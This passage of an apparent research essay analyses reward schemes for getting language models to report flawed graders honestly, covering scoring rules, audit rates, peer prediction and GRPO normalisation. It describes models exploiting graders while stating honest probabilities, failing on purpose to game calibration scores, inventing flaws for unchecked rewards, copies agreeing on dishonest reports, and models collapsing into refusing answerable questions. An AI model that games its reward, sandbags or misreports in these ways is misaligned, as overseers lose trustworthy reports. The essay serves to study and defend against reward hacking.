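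The developer can use similar multiplication to check high reports more often without giving the model a reason to understate its probability. Suppose the developer checks half of the episodes where the model states at least 0.5 and 5% of the others, and multiplies the loss by 2 in the first group and by 20 in the second. A model with m = 0.7 then loses 0.21 on average if it states 0.7. If it states 0.1 to avoid a check, it loses 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57 on average, because the larger multiplier offsets the lower chance of a check. With 200 high reports in 1,000 episodes, the developer makes 100 + 40 = 140 checks.

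The drawback is that a few scores become very large. A model that gives a 0.1 probability that a grader is flawed loses 16.2 if the flaw is real and the developer checks. Low reports are also harder to verify than high ones, since the checker has to establish that the grader has no flaw at all.

Seeded tasks avoid that search, but they can distort the probabilities. If half of the seeded graders are flawed and only a fifth of the ordinary ones are, a model scored only on seeded tasks will learn to state probabilities calibrated to those tasks. Evidence that justifies 80% on a seeded task (odds of 4 to 1) justifies only 50% on an ordinary one, where the prior odds of a flaw are a quarter as high. The developer should either make the proportion of flawed graders the same in both groups or adjust the stated probabilities for the difference before acting on them.

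### An exploit with an honest report

A proper score rewards a model for stating its probability truthfully, whether or not it exploits the flaw. A model that is certain of a flaw can therefore exploit it, state a probability of 1 and lose nothing on the score. If its pass still counts, it earns 1, while an equally truthful model that attempts the task honestly earns p. The developer learns about the flaw, but training still favors exploiting it.

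A badly chosen question can make this worse. Che and colleagues show that a model rewarded only for accurately estimating its own chance of success may gain by failing on purpose. If its honest answers are right 30% of the time, it loses 0.21 on average by stating 0.3, but it loses nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0. They recommend adding a reward for correctness with a weight above 1, so that a better answer earns more on every question. This remedy depends on a sound grader. If the grader is flawed, a model could submit a known exploit, state that it will certainly pass, and receive both the reward for correctness and a perfect score for its estimate, while the developer learns nothing about the flaw. The developer should therefore ask the model about the grader rather than about its submission.

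If a high stated probability cancels the episode's score, the statement has consequences beyond the Brier score, and the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty no longer applies. Chen and Kash examine the general problem of scoring beliefs that are used to make a decision in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*.

Suppose the developer cancels the score when r reaches some limit c. A model that has exploited a flaw and believes m, which is above c, gives up E by being honest. Its best lie is a statement just below c, which increases its expected Brier loss by (m − c)². If the developer multiplies the Brier loss by a weight w and checks a fraction q of episodes at random, honesty earns at least as much when

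w ≥ E/(q(m − c)²).

The table uses E = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Model's belief that the grader is flawed | Weight needed if every episode is checked | Weight needed if one in ten is checked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 40 |
| 90% | 6.25 | 62.5 |
| 70% | 25 | 250 |
| 55% | 400 | 4,000 |

A moderate weight can get a truthful report from a model that is certain, but no weight works for every belief. Bergemann and colleagues derive a similar condition for agents that report privately known types. Their weight must be at least M/δ, where M is the most an agent's own payoff can rise from misreporting and δ is the smallest amount by which a misreport lowers its score. They assume a finite list of types, so δ has a positive minimum. Here δ has no positive minimum, because the model's belief can be arbitrarily close to c, where a tiny understatement is enough to keep the pass.

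A gradual reduction works better than a sudden cancellation. If the episode earns E(1 − r) instead of E, the model does best by stating

r = m − E/(2qw),

as long as this is above 0. With E = 1, w = 5 and a check on every episode, a model that is 90% sure states 80%. Since every model with the same E understates by the same 10 points, the developer can add them back.

The developer could also leave the episode's score unchanged and use the stated probability only to decide which graders to repair before later episodes. The model then can't lose its pass because of the probability it states, so the Brier score works as intended, but the model still gets full reward for the exploit until the developer repairs the grader. This may be acceptable if many attempts use the same grader and repairs are quick.

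### Scoring against an imperfect checker

A checker that confirms a share s of real flaws and a share f of invented ones also distorts the score, because the model will learn to predict the checker's verdict. If s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a model that is 70% sure of a flaw expects a confirmation with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and it maximizes its expected score by stating 0.66. The judge of policy violations discussed earlier had s = 0.9 and f = 0.73, so a model certain that a grader was sound would still state a 0.73 probability of a flaw.

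Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for this when the developer knows the error rates. Write S₁ for the ordinary score if the grader is flawed and S₀ for the score if it is sound. The corrected scores are

- after a confirmation, ((1 − f)S₁ − (1 − s)S₀)/(s − f)
- after a refutation, (sS₀ − fS₁)/(s − f)

For a statement of 0.7, S₁ is −0.09 and S₀ is −0.49. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the corrected score is −0.04 after a confirmation and −0.54 after a refutation. If the grader is flawed, the model gets the first score 90% of the time and the second 10%, so its average is −0.09, the same score it would get with a perfect checker. The average also matches the perfect checker's score when the grader is sound, so honesty is again the single best choice.

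Dividing by s − f adds noise because it widens the gap between the two scores. The gap grows from 0.40 to 0.50 in this example, and about sixfold for the judge of policy violations. It grows without limit as s approaches f.

The correction also requires that the checker's error rates don't depend on what the model writes, so it would be safer for the checker to examine the grader without seeing the model's stated probability or the reasons for it.

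Seeded tasks can supply s and f, but Liu and Chen estimate them without any true answers, from how often independent people agree. Suppose a fifth of graders are flawed and each reviewer has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. One reviewer flags 26% of graders, two reviewers both flag 17%, and three all flag 14.7%. If we know that fewer than half of graders are flawed, we can work out the error rates and the true share of flawed graders from these three percentages. On seven sets of human judgments, scores based on such estimates ranked people much as scores based on the true answers did. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the idea to predictions about scientific claims, estimating both a substitute for the truth and its error rates from all the participants' answers.

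*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a simpler alternative, which scores each forecast against the group's average forecast after moving that average further from 50%. This scoring is proper only if the adjusted average is unbiased, and a developer couldn't know that without checking some reports.

### Agreement instead of checks

Peer prediction scores reports against other reports instead of the truth. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) distinguishes it from spot-checking, which compares a small share of the reports with known answers. Peer prediction is tempting for reports about graders because asking another model costs much less than asking an engineer.

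Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* what can go wrong when students grade each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but anyone can see its length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they agree perfectly. A reward scheme based only on the grades they give can't distinguish this from agreement about quality, so in some situations every student gets a higher reward by grading on length.

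Gao and colleagues proved that none of the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they knew of reduces the number of spot checks the developer needs. The developer needs no more checks, and often fewer, if it gives every unchecked report the same fixed reward.

For example, suppose that models review graders and earn 1 when their verdict matches a check. A careful review takes effort equivalent to 0.1 of reward, and its verdict matches 90% of the time. A verdict based on a superficial cue, such as the length of the test file, takes no effort and matches half the time. If each review is checked with probability q and unchecked reviews earn a fixed amount, reviewing carefully is worthwhile when 0.9q − 0.1 ≥ 0.5q, so q has to be at least 25%.

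Now suppose that unchecked reviews earn 1 for matching another reviewer. Two careful reviewers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while two that use the cue always agree. For careful reviewing to earn each of them as much as the shared shortcut, the developer needs

0.9q + 0.82(1 − q) − 0.1 ≥ 0.5q + (1 − q),

which gives q of at least 48%. The reward for agreement has nearly doubled the number of checks, because the checks now also have to outweigh the benefit of agreeing on the wrong thing.

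This result assumes that reviewers share an easily observed cue and would settle on it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence from language models. Its method uses a weaker model to judge how well one model's answer predicts another's. Across 85 subjects, larger Llama models scored higher than smaller ones, even though the weaker model was small and from a different family. According to Bergemann and colleagues, training on answers ranked this way also restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost after being trained to deceive. But the models compared across subjects had not been trained to maximize the score, so the comparison is little evidence of what they would do after long training on it.

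Copies of one model make an especially poor panel. They have the same blind spots and respond to the same superficial cues, and an update that teaches one copy a shortcut teaches it to all of them. If every copy learns to exploit flaws and state a probability of 0, they all agree, and a copy that gave an honest probability would lose reward for disagreeing.

The method that Liu and Chen use to estimate error rates also fails when reviewers make identical mistakes, since it assumes that they err independently. In the earlier example, three copies that always agreed would each flag 26% of graders, and any two or all three would jointly flag the same 26%. The equations would then have only one solution, in which the copies never make mistakes and 26% of graders are flawed. In fact, 20% are flawed, and 8 of every 26 flags are false. Liu and Chen can detect reviewers that give every grader the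 same verdict, but not reviewers that share a plausible error.

Models from different developers would be better, though even leading models tend to make the same mistakes, as the earlier figure of about two effective votes among nine judges suggests. A developer could use seeded tasks to measure how often the models are wrong, both individually and together, and use those rates in the corrected score. Disagreement between the models is also an easily obtained sign that a grader deserves a closer look. The developer still has to check some graders on which all the models agree, because a shared mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

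## What reinforcement learning does to the incentive

The bounds on R, K and q all compare average rewards, which would be enough for an agent that reads the rules and picks the option with the highest average. But a model in training changes a little after every batch of attempts, and the change depends on how the software turns rewards into updates. One widely used method discards most of the information about how large each reward was.

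### From rewards to updates

Researchers call a language model a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. The training procedure described at the start is a policy-gradient method. For each sampled reply, the software computes a small change to the model that would make that reply more probable, then multiplies the change by a number called the advantage, which may be negative.

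GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, calculates the advantage by comparing G attempts at the same task. The earlier examples simply subtracted the group's average reward. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. The advantages would be the same if a pass earned 100 instead of 1. This rescaling does no harm when every attempt earns either 0 or 1, but a penalty of K = 10 is meant to count for more than a reward of 1.

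The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, it is 43%. On a task the model can't solve, it is 100%, so a single report that earned a different reward would be the only thing the model learned from.

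### One report among eight attempts

Che and colleagues worked out the effect of the division when an action is so rare that a group contains it at most once. Suppose G = 8, one attempt is a report that earns r, and the other seven earn 0.

- The group average is r/8, so the report is 7r/8 away from it and each other attempt is r/8 away.
- The average squared distance is ((7r/8)² + 7(r/8)²)/8 = 7r²/64, so the standard deviation is √7 × |r|/8.
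- The report's advantage is (7r/8)/(√7 × |r|/8) = +√7 if r is positive and −√7 if it is negative.

The size of r cancels, so the report gets +2.65 or −2.65, depending only on the sign of r, whether that size is 0.01 or 1,000. For a group of size G, the value is ±√(G − 1). If the other attempts all get a reward of 1 instead of 0, only the sign of r − 1 matters.

The table applies this to two schemes that seem acceptable in theory. The first is "pay unless refuted", where the model invents a flaw on a hopeless task (q = 0.1, R = 1.1, K = 10). The second is "pay on confirmation", where the model truthfully reports a flaw that the other seven attempts exploit (q = 0.2, R = 5).

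| | False report among seven fails | True report among seven exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | Earns 1.1, advantage +2.65 (90%) | Earns 0, advantage −2.65 (80%) |
| Someone checks | Earns −10, advantage −2.65 (10%) | Earns 5, advantage +2.65 (20%) |
| Average reward, compared with the other attempts | −0.01 | 0 |
| Average advantage | +2.12 | −1.59 |

So training strongly encourages a false report that loses a little reward on average, and discourages a true one that should break even. Raising K or R to 1,000 would not change the last row. If the developer checks a share q of reports, the average advantage is 2.65 × (1 − 2q) for the false report and 2.65 × (2q − 1) for the true one. Training therefore discourages the false report and encourages the true one only if the developer checks more than half of the reports.

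The compromise borrowed from tax audits gives a reward of 3 for a confirmed report and 0.38 for an unchecked one at q = 0.28. It fails for both false and true reports. An unchecked false report scores higher than the failed attempts it is compared with, and an unchecked true report scores lower than the exploits.

The division does help true reports under "pay unless refuted". With R = 1.1, a lone true report among seven exploits always earns slightly more than they do, so it gets +2.65, and a larger R would not raise that. The 110% suggested in *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* would therefore work as well as 200%. If the software only subtracted the average, the same report would get +0.0875, about a thirtieth as much.

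A reward R below 1 for reporting is less safe, even when it exceeds what silent exploitation earns on average. With a = 0.2 and L = 1, that average is 0.6, which is below R = 0.7. But if audits catch none of the seven exploits, each earns 1 and the report has the lowest reward in the group.

| Exploits caught, out of seven | Chance | Advantage of a report worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0% | −2.65 |
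| 1 | 36.7% | −0.02 |
| 2 | 27.5% | +0.28 |
| 3 or more | 14.8% | +0.58 on average |

The average advantage is −0.40, so training discourages the report. At this audit rate, no penalty L is large enough to make the advantage positive. To keep R below 1 with L = 1, audits would have to catch about 28% of exploits while reports are rare, nearly twice the 15% required in theory.

### When several attempts report

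The size of the penalty starts to matter again once a group contains several reports with different outcomes. Suppose two attempts invent a flaw and six fail, with R = 1.1 and K = 10 as before. If neither report meets a check, each gets +1.73. If a check refutes one of them, their advantages add up to −1.98, and if checks refute both, each gets −1.73. On average, the total is

3.46 × (1 − 2q) − 3.95 × q(1 − q),

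which is 0 at q = 0.37. The same calculation for other groups gives the table.

| False reports among eight attempts | Checking rate above which training discourages them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 7 | 26% |
| Any number, going by average reward | 10% |

If a developer checked 30% of reports, false reports on hopeless tasks would therefore spread until a typical group contained three or four, even though each loses 2.23 on average. Che and colleagues found that models that can answer or abstain also settle at a stable rate, which depends on the size of the group rather than the size of the penalty.

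In their analysis, the distortion eases once the rare action occurs in more than one in G attempts, where G is the group size. With large groups, training then pushes in the direction predicted from the average reward, though at a different speed. Their calculations used groups of up to 1,024 attempts. With groups of eight, the required checking rate never gets close to 10%.

### Rewards that keep their size

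The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi mention. The lone false report then has an average advantage of 7/8 × (−0.01) ≈ −0.009, and the lone true report has one of 0, as the payoff model predicts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for audits in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. Without the division, the average update depends only on each exploit's chance of being audited multiplied by the change in its reward when it is caught.

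Individual results vary widely around this average, though. Nine times in ten, the false report gets +0.96, and one time in ten it gets −8.75. Training software often limits the size of very large updates, and many optimizers (the programs that apply the updates) rescale them. Both could weaken the rare large penalty again.

A developer who wants to keep the division can leave unchecked reports out of the update. Then a checked false report among seven failures always gets −2.65, and a checked true report among seven exploits always gets +2.65, so training discourages false reports and encourages true ones at any q above 0. The problems with this rule in groups with mixed results remain.

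The developer could also check every report while reports are rare, when the distortion is greatest and checking takes the least work. If 1% of 1,000 attempts end in a report, the developer has ten reports to check. The checking rate can come down later, but with groups of eight and K = 10, the table suggests it should stay above 50% wherever a lone false report might appear. On hopeless tasks, it probably needs to stay above 50% for the whole run.

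Very large penalties cause another problem when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has three passes and four fails, and the gap between their advantages is 2.02. Adding one refuted report that earns −10 raises the standard deviation enough to shrink the gap to 0.29, and even the failed attempts get a positive advantage. The model learns not to make that report but learns very little about how to do the task.

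### Audits during training

Li and colleagues tested audits in two programming and arithmetic environments with known loopholes, starting with models that already exploited the grader in about a quarter of attempts. Their usual penalty corresponds to L = 1 on a scale where a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0.

In the programming environment, they audited a third of the passing attempts, chosen individually at random. After 40 training steps, between 46% and 56% of attempts were exploits. The payoff model partly explains this, because at a = 0.33 exploitation still earns 0.34 on average, more than an honest attempt at a hard task. The division strengthens the incentive to exploit on those tasks. Whatever the size of L, a lone exploit among failed attempts gets a positive average advantage when audits catch it less than half the time.

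The researchers then changed how they chose which passes to audit. They checked every pass in the groups with the fewest passes, then moved to groups with more until the audit budget ran out. Exploitation fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits. Training gives the largest boost to an exploit that is the only pass in its group, so catching that exploit helps most. In one run, a penalty equivalent to L = 0.25 also worked, which fits the claim that the penalty's size hardly matters once the software divides by the spread.

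In the arithmetic environment, they also tried random audits with a penalty large enough to make up for the exploits the audits missed, equivalent to L of about 6. This also reduced exploitation, but the models ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with the targeted audits. Rare audits with large penalties can therefore work, but the model learns somewhat less.

Targeted audits fit less well with rewarding reports. When seven attempts exploit a flaw and the eighth reports it, the group has many passes and would be among the last to be audited. Yet audits of those exploits are what would make a report worth less than 1 better than exploiting the flaw. A developer who relies on audits to keep R low would have to reserve some audits for such groups.

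### What happened when abstaining earned a reward

Most experiments on the size of a reward for not attempting a task concern abstaining, where a model says it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. In *TruthRL*, an existing training method, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns an amount the developer chooses. If that amount is −0.9, the model should in theory abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the amount to 0 should raise that threshold to 50%.

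In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of five rewards for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered almost every question. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further made little difference, and sometimes the models answered slightly more. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 73.9% of one set of trivia questions when the reward was −0.5, and 72.7% when it was 0 or 0.5.

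This is close to what the division predicts. The researchers used groups of five, so a lone abstention among four wrong answers gets an advantage of √4 = 2 whether its reward is −0.9 or 0.5. If its reward is −1, its advantage is 0. They didn't test whether removing the division would restore control, so other causes may contribute.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the same effect an "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, most of the groups from which their models learned about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer encourages the model to abstain, and it may stop answering questions it could have learned to get right.

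The remedy rewards abstaining only when none of the attempts in the group is correct. In its first stage, much of the training rewards only correct answers. On one set of questions, a model trained with the fixed reward answered 34.9% correctly and abstained on 53.6%. With the remedy, it answered 42.7% correctly and abstained on 40.6%, but wrong answers rose from 11.5% to 16.7%.

A developer could use the same comparison to check claims that a task is impossible. If another attempt in the group solves the task without an exploit, the claim is false. With p = 0.1, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the other seven attempts passes, so about half of these false claims would need no separate check. The developer would have to make sure that the pass wasn't an exploit, and a group with no passes wouldn't show whether the task is possible.

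*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. If a share u of the attempted answers in a group is correct, abstaining should earn 1 − 2u, which is 1 when every answer is wrong and −1 when every answer is right. Changing the reward directly also changed the group's average and spread, and so the advantage of correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. *TIAR* therefore calculates the advantages with the fixed rewards first, then adds the adjustment to the abstentions.

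The software could preserve the sizes of R and K by using the same order, calculating advantages for the ordinary attempts and then adding the reward or penalty to any reports. But in *TIAR*, results didn't change smoothly with the strength of the adjustment. A strength of 1 gave the best results overall, while at 0.3 both accuracy and the quality of abstentions collapsed. Each setting had only one run, so the collapse may have been due to chance.

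### A collapse without the division

Some dangers remain even without the division. Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a method that only subtracts an average. They chose 500 questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering one of these questions fell from 100% to under 1% after ten updates.

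The cause was a group of harder questions in the same training data. Answering them lost reward on average, so updates on them made the model less willing to answer in general. When the researchers removed the effect of the rewards on the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 100%.

Once the model rarely answers, training includes few attempts in which answering could earn a higher reward. If the model takes one of two actions with probability x, the average update is proportional to x(1 − x). That product is 0.25 at x = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at x = 0.001. Many developers add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues show that this pull shrinks by the same factor. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten updates and took more than 6,000 to recover.

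The repair removes the model's choice of whether to answer by having it answer every question during training and give a confidence. The model earns a Brier score for the confidence on top of a reward for correct answers. When people use the model, they see an answer only if its confidence is above a fixed threshold. The share of questions with an answer above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

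A decision rule outside the model can follow the payoffs much more closely. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's chance of success as it writes and stops it when the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. Changing that reward produced the full range of abstention rates without retraining the model. Similarly, a developer could ask the model for the probability that the grader is flawed with every attempt, and let software decide which probabilities count as reports. Exploiting the grader would still be rewarded, though.

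The results about the division should carry over to reports, because the arithmetic applies to any rare action. The risk that a habit learned on hard tasks will spread to easy ones should carry over too, and it also appeared in the coding model that learned to decline almost everything. The speed of the collapse may not carry over, because abstaining always earned the same reward in these experiments, whereas most false reports would earn nothing if the developer required a demonstration.

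### Paying for a demonstrated bug

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran the closest experiment to rewarding models for reports in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave small coding models programs that were either correct or had one planted error. A model could call a program correct, which always earned a fixed amount, or call it buggy and supply an input that made it fail. Calling it buggy earned a different amount if software confirmed the failure, and 0 otherwise. They also used logic puzzles with the same structure.

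Calling a buggy program correct is like silently exploiting a flawed grader when there are no audits. Every report is checked, so q = 1, and refuted reports carry no penalty. The software subtracts the group average without rescaling the result. If a model's demonstrations work 73.5% of the time, as they did for one of the coding models before this training, reporting should have a higher expected reward than silence when the reward for a working demonstration is more than 1/0.735 = 1.36 times the reward for silence.

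This simple rule did well. In seven combinations of model and task, including one on abstaining, no run with a reward above the threshold ended with the model almost always choosing the dishonest or evasive answer. Runs well below the threshold generally did. Some runs just above the threshold moved toward dishonesty before recovering, so a developer who stopped early might wrongly conclude that the reward was too small.

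Besides deterring false reports, checks helped the models get better at demonstrating their claims. On one set of puzzles, with the reward at 95% of the threshold, all four runs with real checks first became less honest, then recovered because better demonstrations earned the reward more often. Four other runs rewarded reports at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all collapsed. Under "pay unless refuted", a low q shares some of this weakness, since most reports earn R regardless of quality.

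The most surprising result is that too large a reward for confirmed bugs led the two coding models to report bugs in correct programs. No demonstration could succeed on a correct program, so a false report earned nothing, while silence always earned a fixed reward. Yet when the reward for a confirmed bug was about four times the reward for silence, the models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs. The updates that encouraged reports on buggy programs had also encouraged them on correct ones. When the reward was about 2.7 times as large as the one for silence, the models did roughly as well on correct programs as before training.

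No bound based on payoffs would have predicted this, because the models had no incentive to make false reports. This result is another reason to keep R only moderately above E, even with a perfect checker. A developer could start with a generous reward and lower it once the model's reports had improved. On the harder puzzles, three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the lower reward, while similar models trained at that reward from the start were at most 47% honest.

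These small models were asked to find planted errors in short programs, whereas a model that encounters a flawed grader is usually working on another task. No published experiment seems to have varied both R and q for reports about graders to measure how they interact in training.

### Reports the model never tries

A reward can only strengthen behavior that occurs. If a model reports a flawed grader once in 1,000 times, a group of eight attempts contains a report 0.8% of the time. In the other groups, R has no effect, however large it is. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an exploration problem.

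A reporting tool and a suitable prompt may be enough to produce reports that training can reward. In the experiment by Gomez, models with the tool reported in 16.4% of episodes. If attempts were independent, 1 − 0.836⁸ = 76% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one report. But reports cluster on the flaws that models notice most easily, so some tasks would produce many reports and others almost none. Training would therefore teach the model to report the obvious flaws first.

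If a model never reports certain flaws, the developer can provide training examples. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained their coding models on correct programs and on buggy ones paired with working demonstrations, so the models already reported bugs often before they received any reward. The examples should include honest attempts at tasks with sound graders, or the model may learn that every task calls for a report.

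The start of training matters most, because once training discourages reports, they become rarer and there are fewer chances to reinforce them. "Pay on confirmation" at q = 0.2 is especially risky at this stage, since four out of five true reports would count as failures. *Avalon-M1* found a decline in outside reports, which suggests adding the reward early, before training without it has made reports rare.

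A lack of exploration can also limit false reports. A model that never invents a flaw can't learn that doing so is rewarded, so a badly chosen q might go unnoticed for a long time. Honest mistakes make this protection unreliable. If a model sincerely but wrongly reports a sound grader as flawed on a hopeless task, and earns 1.1 because nobody checks, it gets the same update as a model that made the flaw up.

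### Does a model have to want the reward?

The calculations here require only that the software reinforces behavior with a positive advantage and discourages behavior with a negative one. This can work without the model preferring high reward, just as breeding can make a crop taller without any plant wanting to be tall. The calculations are therefore compatible with the earlier objection that models do not naturally prefer high reward, which some critics sum up as "reward is not the optimization target".

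Whether a model understands its reward or only learns from updates still matters in practice, most clearly when the developer relies on the threat of a penalty. An agent that understood the rules would stop inventing flaws as soon as it learned that K was 1,000 and that the developer checked one report in 900. A model that learns only from updates would have to receive the penalty first. The chance that none of its first 100 false reports is checked is (899/900)¹⁰⁰, or about 89%, and each unchecked report would make the next false one more likely. The experiments with stated payoffs suggest that telling a model about the stakes may change what it does, but a developer can't count on that.

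Reinforcement also doesn't determine what the model learns. Rewarding a true report strengthens whatever produced it, which might be care about the developer's intentions, a habit of complaining about strict tests, or an interest in reward. All three earn R on the same training tasks. They would lead to different behavior with a sound but strict grader, or in ordinary use where reports earn nothing, so a developer would have to test the trained model in those situations to tell them apart.
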